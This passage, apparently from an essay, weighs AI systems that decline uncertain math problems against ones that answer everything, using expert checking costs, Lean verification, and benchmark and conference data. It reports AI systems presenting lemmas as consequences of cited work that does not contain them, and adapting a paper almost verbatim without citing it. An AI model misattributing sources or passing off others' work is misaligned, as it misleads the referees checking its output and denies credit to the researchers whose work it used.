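However, the table doesn't count errors that the group misses. If its checks miss one error in five, then after 1,000 hours of reading the group would accept about ten wrong answers from the system that answers everything, compared with two from the cautious one. Most mathematicians would accept one fewer right answer to avoid eight wrong ones.

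A system can also save experts' time by ranking its answers instead of withholding some. If the system that answers everything ranked its answers well, the group could read the top 60 and stop, with the same result as if the system had declined the rest.

In the model, the problems are interchangeable. That assumption is reasonable for a company working through hundreds of Erdős problems, but less so for a researcher who needs one particular lemma. If the researcher has ten hours free, the chance of getting the lemma equals the system's overall accuracy. If the system declines, the researcher may save the ten hours but still doesn't have the lemma. Feng and colleagues' claim is about scaling up AI assistance, and it fits the company much better than the researcher.

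Computing also costs money. Suppose each attempt costs k in computing and each check costs H in expert time. Trying N problems costs kN + cNH and yields caN right answers, so the cost of each right answer is

k/(ca) + H/a.

The computing cost of each correct answer depends on overall accuracy, and the checking cost depends on conditional accuracy. Checking costs more than computing when cH is greater than k. In First Proof's third round, GPT-6 Astra cost $3.60 per problem and solved seven of ten. If checking each proof took ten hours of an expert's time and cost $1,000, each correct proof would have cost about $5 in computing and $1,430 in checking.

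### How much checking First Proof's second round took

The second round, in June 2026, gives a rough measure of checking time. The organizers ran four systems: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro on its own, ProofCouncil, a harness from UCLA, and a harness from Princeton called Momus. Abouzaid and colleagues report that thirty referees then spent two days at Harvard grading 39 solutions. If they worked eight hours a day, that is about 12 expert hours per solution, close to the ten in the model. Two or three referees graded each solution, so a mathematician working alone might need less time, though with a greater risk of missing an error.

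Producing GPT-5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117. Checking them at $100 an hour would have cost about $12,000. Harnesses cost much more to run: ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and UCLA's cost $4,799. Even for ProofCouncil, computing probably cost less than careful human checking would have. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro got four or five problems right and ProofCouncil six or seven, depending on how one counts borderline cases.

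The referees spent some of their time on proofs built around false claims. UCLA's solution to Problem 3, about weighted sums of random variables, relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with an explicit counterexample. The solution presented this lemma and another key step as consequences of published work, but neither seems to appear in the cited sources. On Problem 1, Momus tried to prove that a certain mathematical structure doesn't exist, although it does.

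Other solutions were correct but hard to read. Moskowitz reports that some took a mathematician hours to decipher. The organizer Mohammed Abouzaid told him that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". UCLA's correct solution to Problem 1 was so pedantic in places that the referees had trouble following it. Declining more often would have spared the referees many of the false proofs, but it wouldn't have made the correct ones clearer.

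The round's grading gave the systems no reason to decline, and the prompt OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.5 Pro included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". The referees' workload therefore reflects systems that answered nearly everything. It supports the claim that checking takes a lot of work, but it doesn't show how many right answers these systems would have lost by declining.

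### Whether any error rate is low enough

Kontorovich argues that even a tiny error rate makes unverified AI proofs unusable. If each step of an argument has a 99% chance of being right and the steps are independent, a 1,000-step argument has a 0.004% chance of being entirely right. Kontorovich allows that better models may overcome this problem, but thinks a deeper one would remain. A mathematician who receives 100 papers, one of them wrong, must read all 100 to find it. Checking a research paper may be almost as hard as writing it, and the reader could still miss the error.

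Papers written by people contain errors too, but Kontorovich says mathematicians have learned to judge a paper's reliability from signs such as the quality of the writing and the handling of special cases. Those signs are less useful when every paper comes from the same system. Kontorovich concludes that improving accuracy to 99.999% wouldn't solve the problem.

That conclusion is too strong. In the earlier lemma example, the researcher stood to lose 200 hours by relying on a false result, but still did best by using a lemma unchecked when confidence in it was above about 96%. A system known to be right 99% of the time would be extremely useful to that researcher.

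Kontorovich's argument is stronger when results build on one another. If a theory depends on 100 independent results, each 99% likely to be right, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are right. If each is 99.999% likely to be right, the chance rises to 99.9%, which is probably better than much of the existing literature. So unverified proofs would be usable if their error rate were low enough, and the more of them a piece of work relies on, the lower that rate must be.

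It is hard to confirm that the error rate is so low. If experts check n papers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below 1% would therefore take about 300 papers, or 3,000 hours at ten hours each, and showing that it is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 papers, more than any group of experts could check. The estimate would also apply only to similar papers from the same system. Kontorovich therefore has a good practical case for machine-checked proofs of results that many others will build on. Kontorovich advises the organization that develops Lean, and discloses this in the paper.

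### A conference with too many papers

Theoretical computer science already has trouble finding enough readers. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. Despite those rules, STOC's public list shows 1,665 papers, about 17 for each of the 99 committee members. Each paper normally needs several reviews, although outside reviewers share the work.

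The STOC call for papers limits each author to five papers and requires all authors to use their names, post each paper publicly and disclose any substantial use of AI. An author must also appear in a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The committee's stated concerns are the number of papers, the likely rise in mediocre ones, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results, not wrong proofs. Even if every submission were correct, the committee would still have twice as many to read. STOC's experience is therefore good evidence for Feng and colleagues' premise that expert attention is scarce, but weaker evidence for their conclusion, because a more accurate AI could worsen the shortage by producing more papers that deserve a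 careful reading.

AI may not explain the whole increase, but submissions to other conferences have also grown quickly. The STOC committee notes that submissions to SODA, another theory conference, rose by half in a year. Submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, tripled to 60,000.

### Answers that a machine can check

If a program can check an answer, wrong attempts use computing time but almost no expert time. In August 2026, three researchers working with Claude announced a Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, the smallest size for which mathematicians hadn't known whether one existed. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions, so a program can confirm the result with a short calculation that compares about 223,000 pairs of rows. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* also describes the counterexample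 to the Jacobian conjecture that Claude Fable 5 helped find in July. The counterexample is an explicit formula, and others verified it in the proof checker Isabelle within a day.

Most theorems need a proof rather than an example, so machine checking usually requires Lean or a similar program. In October 2026, OpenAI showed that this can be done on a large scale by releasing 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, from about 4,000 attempted problems. If each family corresponds to one problem, about nine in ten attempts led to no published result, and outside mathematicians didn't have to read those attempts.

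In the release, 156 families (about 42%) had a complete Lean certificate. A mathematician would still have to compare each formal statement with the original question, which would take 156 hours if each comparison took an hour. The other 216 families had no complete certificate, so experts would have to check the proofs themselves. At ten hours per family, this would take one expert 2,160 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Many of the proofs are probably longer and harder than First Proof's, so ten hours may be an underestimate.

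AI checkers could take over some of this work. According to the *Notes*, OSVerify, the two-part checker from Nie and colleagues, found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in each of 11 preprints from the release. The 11 results aren't necessarily false, because the mistakes may be easy to repair. In another case, three leading AI systems reviewed a number theory paper for 12 rounds without finding an error, and OSVerify then found one. The *Notes* is by someone who has worked with OSVerify's developers, and it uses these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often OSVerify succeeds.

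Lean can't yet do all the checking, because writing a formal proof is hard in itself. *AIProver* (2026) cites ArXivLean, a benchmark of recent research theorems, on which no model could prove more than 20%. *LeanMarathon* (2026) adds that a written proof may leave steps implicit or contain errors, so a system translating it into Lean must often work out the detailed argument itself. Greater capability would therefore also improve reliability, because models could put more of their correct proofs into a form a machine can check.

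A good checker can also make a system more capable, as Aletheia showed. In another example, from the *Notes*, GPT-5.5 Pro alone produced a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while Rethlas, a loop of a generator and a verifier built on GPT-5.5, produced a correct one in 44 minutes. In such a system, the verifier's judgment affects both how many problems the system solves and how often its answers are right, so it is hard to improve one without the other.

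### Open problems that AI rarely solves

Capability limits AI on the hardest problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. A human solution to each had to merit a paper in a high-level journal.

Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The researchers fixed each formal statement in advance, and the checking program accepted only a proof or disproof of exactly that statement. The researchers therefore didn't need an expert to read the failed attempts.

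| Model | Conjectures settled | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (pre-release) | 2 of 68 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 68 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 68 | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra's other 66 attempts reached the spending limit without a verified proof. The model and its checker therefore had a coverage of 3% and a conditional accuracy of 100%. Their answers could not be made more reliable, but 97% of the conjectures remained open. At $300 per attempt, each solution cost about $10,000 in computing and almost nothing in checking, the reverse of the model's costs in First Proof.

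A larger budget helped only a little. OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the researchers used a cheaper model's prices, and the failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Later attempts with larger budgets and different settings brought the number of settled conjectures to five, at a cost of more than $220,000. The model settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. But 56 others remained unsolved after two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total. More attempts can recover solutions that a model finds some of the time, but these results suggest that most of the 68 conjectures were beyond this model at that cost.

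As Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge, the scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model might find an argument but fail to write it in Lean.

By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's October release. The solved share rose from 3% to 25%, but the two figures aren't comparable as scores because the later one combines everyone's efforts and has no fixed budget.

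Results also depend heavily on the kind of problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose questions have known answers. The model has almost no room left to improve by solving more of those questions, but it has a great deal of room on Bloom's open problems. Anyone who claims that either reliability or capability limits AI in mathematics therefore needs to specify which problems they mean, and the claim may be out of date within months.

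### Correct proofs that people don't understand or credit

Even a correct proof of an important theorem may be of limited use until mathematicians understand it. *LeanMarathon* describes how Terence Tao divides AI-assisted mathematics into generating proofs, verifying them and digesting them, where digesting means working out what the ideas are and how others can use them. AI has made generating proofs much faster, and Lean can do much of the verification, but people still do most of the digesting.

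In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude. The *Notes* report that it came as a Lean file of about 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Reading the file at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Lean establishes that the proof is correct, but mathematicians who want to apply its method elsewhere need a much shorter explanation.

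A person can sometimes improve an AI proof by explaining it. One of GPT-6 Astra's Erdős results concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that such sets can't be packed much more tightly than 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The model disproved this with a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom rewrote it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this more natural. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the current explanations of all five AI solutions as placeholders until experts write full papers.

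Code that passes Lean's checks can still be hard for others to build on. *AIProver* cites an expert review of a formalization by Claude. The review found that the model was good at repairing individual proofs but poor at choosing definitions and organizing the work for reuse.

Giving proper credit is a separate problem. In the second round of First Proof, the referees found missing or incorrect references in 23 of the 39 solutions, although all the systems had been told to cite their sources. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had also written the problem. Two of the three didn't cite the paper, and one of those two followed it almost line by line in places, even using the same labels. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a journal would probably reject a person's paper immediately for this.

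Similar concerns followed OpenAI's August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which all ten results had Lean certificates. According to the *Notes*, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Lean can't settle such a dispute because, as *From Solvers to Research* points out, a result's novelty, its importance and the human contribution to it need separate evidence even when the proof is machine-checked.

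Abstention doesn't help much when a proof is correct but copies someone else's or can't be followed, because a system that declines when it might be wrong will still release that proof. Developers could add a separate check that withholds a proof until the system has compared it with the closest published work. That would lower coverage further, and experts would lose some correct answers that they might have been happy to attribute themselves.

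### Fields without proof checkers

Theoretical physics uses long calculations like those in mathematics, but physicists rarely have a formal checker for them. Suppose a model does 50 research calculations that would each take an expert a day, and gets 49 right.

If a physicist could check an answer only by repeating the calculation, checking all 50 would take 50 days and find one error. Kontorovich describes a similar situation, in which most of the reader's effort goes into confirming work that was already right. Physicists can often do quicker checks, such as testing a special case with a known answer or comparing a formula with a numerical simulation. These checks catch many mistakes but can miss an error that affects only the general case.

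The physicist's own calculation could also be wrong. When a model is right more often than the people who check it, a disagreement is weak evidence that the model is wrong. An operator who withheld every answer that differed from the physicist's could lose some correct ones.

For a model this accurate, capability wouldn't be the main limit on well-defined calculations of this length. It might still be the limit in open-ended physics, where a researcher must also decide what to calculate and which approximations to trust. With 49 right answers out of 50, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy runs from about 90% to almost 100%. A physicist who needs ten such results for one paper would have about a 35% chance of getting them all right at the lower end of that range, and nearly 100% at the upper end. The physicist should still check the results the paper depends on most.

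In laboratory science, checking an AI system's suggestion may require an experiment, and a wrong one can take up weeks of equipment and staff time. Suppose a laboratory can test 25 chemical compounds a year. One system suggests 100 compounds, of which 10% work, and another suggests 30, of which 25% work. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the same as for proofs.

| Compounds the laboratory can test | Successes from 100 suggestions | Successes from 30 suggestions |
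|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.5 |

A small laboratory would find more than twice as many useful compounds with the selective system, but one that could test everything would find more with the longer list. Reliability is likely to matter more in laboratory work than in mathematics, because laboratories can't test candidates with almost no effort, as mathematicians can test proofs with Lean. A computer simulation can screen out some bad candidates but can also reject good ones.

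Experimental results are also less certain than Lean's proof checks. A compound may fail because the sample was contaminated, and an error in the procedure can make a useless compound look promising. The laboratory may need to repeat the test, which makes each lead more expensive to check and justifies a higher threshold. But testing a wrong lead can still be useful, because a failed experiment can reveal something new, such as an unexpected side effect.

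To estimate how many good leads it was missing by using a selective system, the laboratory could use two or three of its 25 tests each year on compounds chosen at random from those the system declined.
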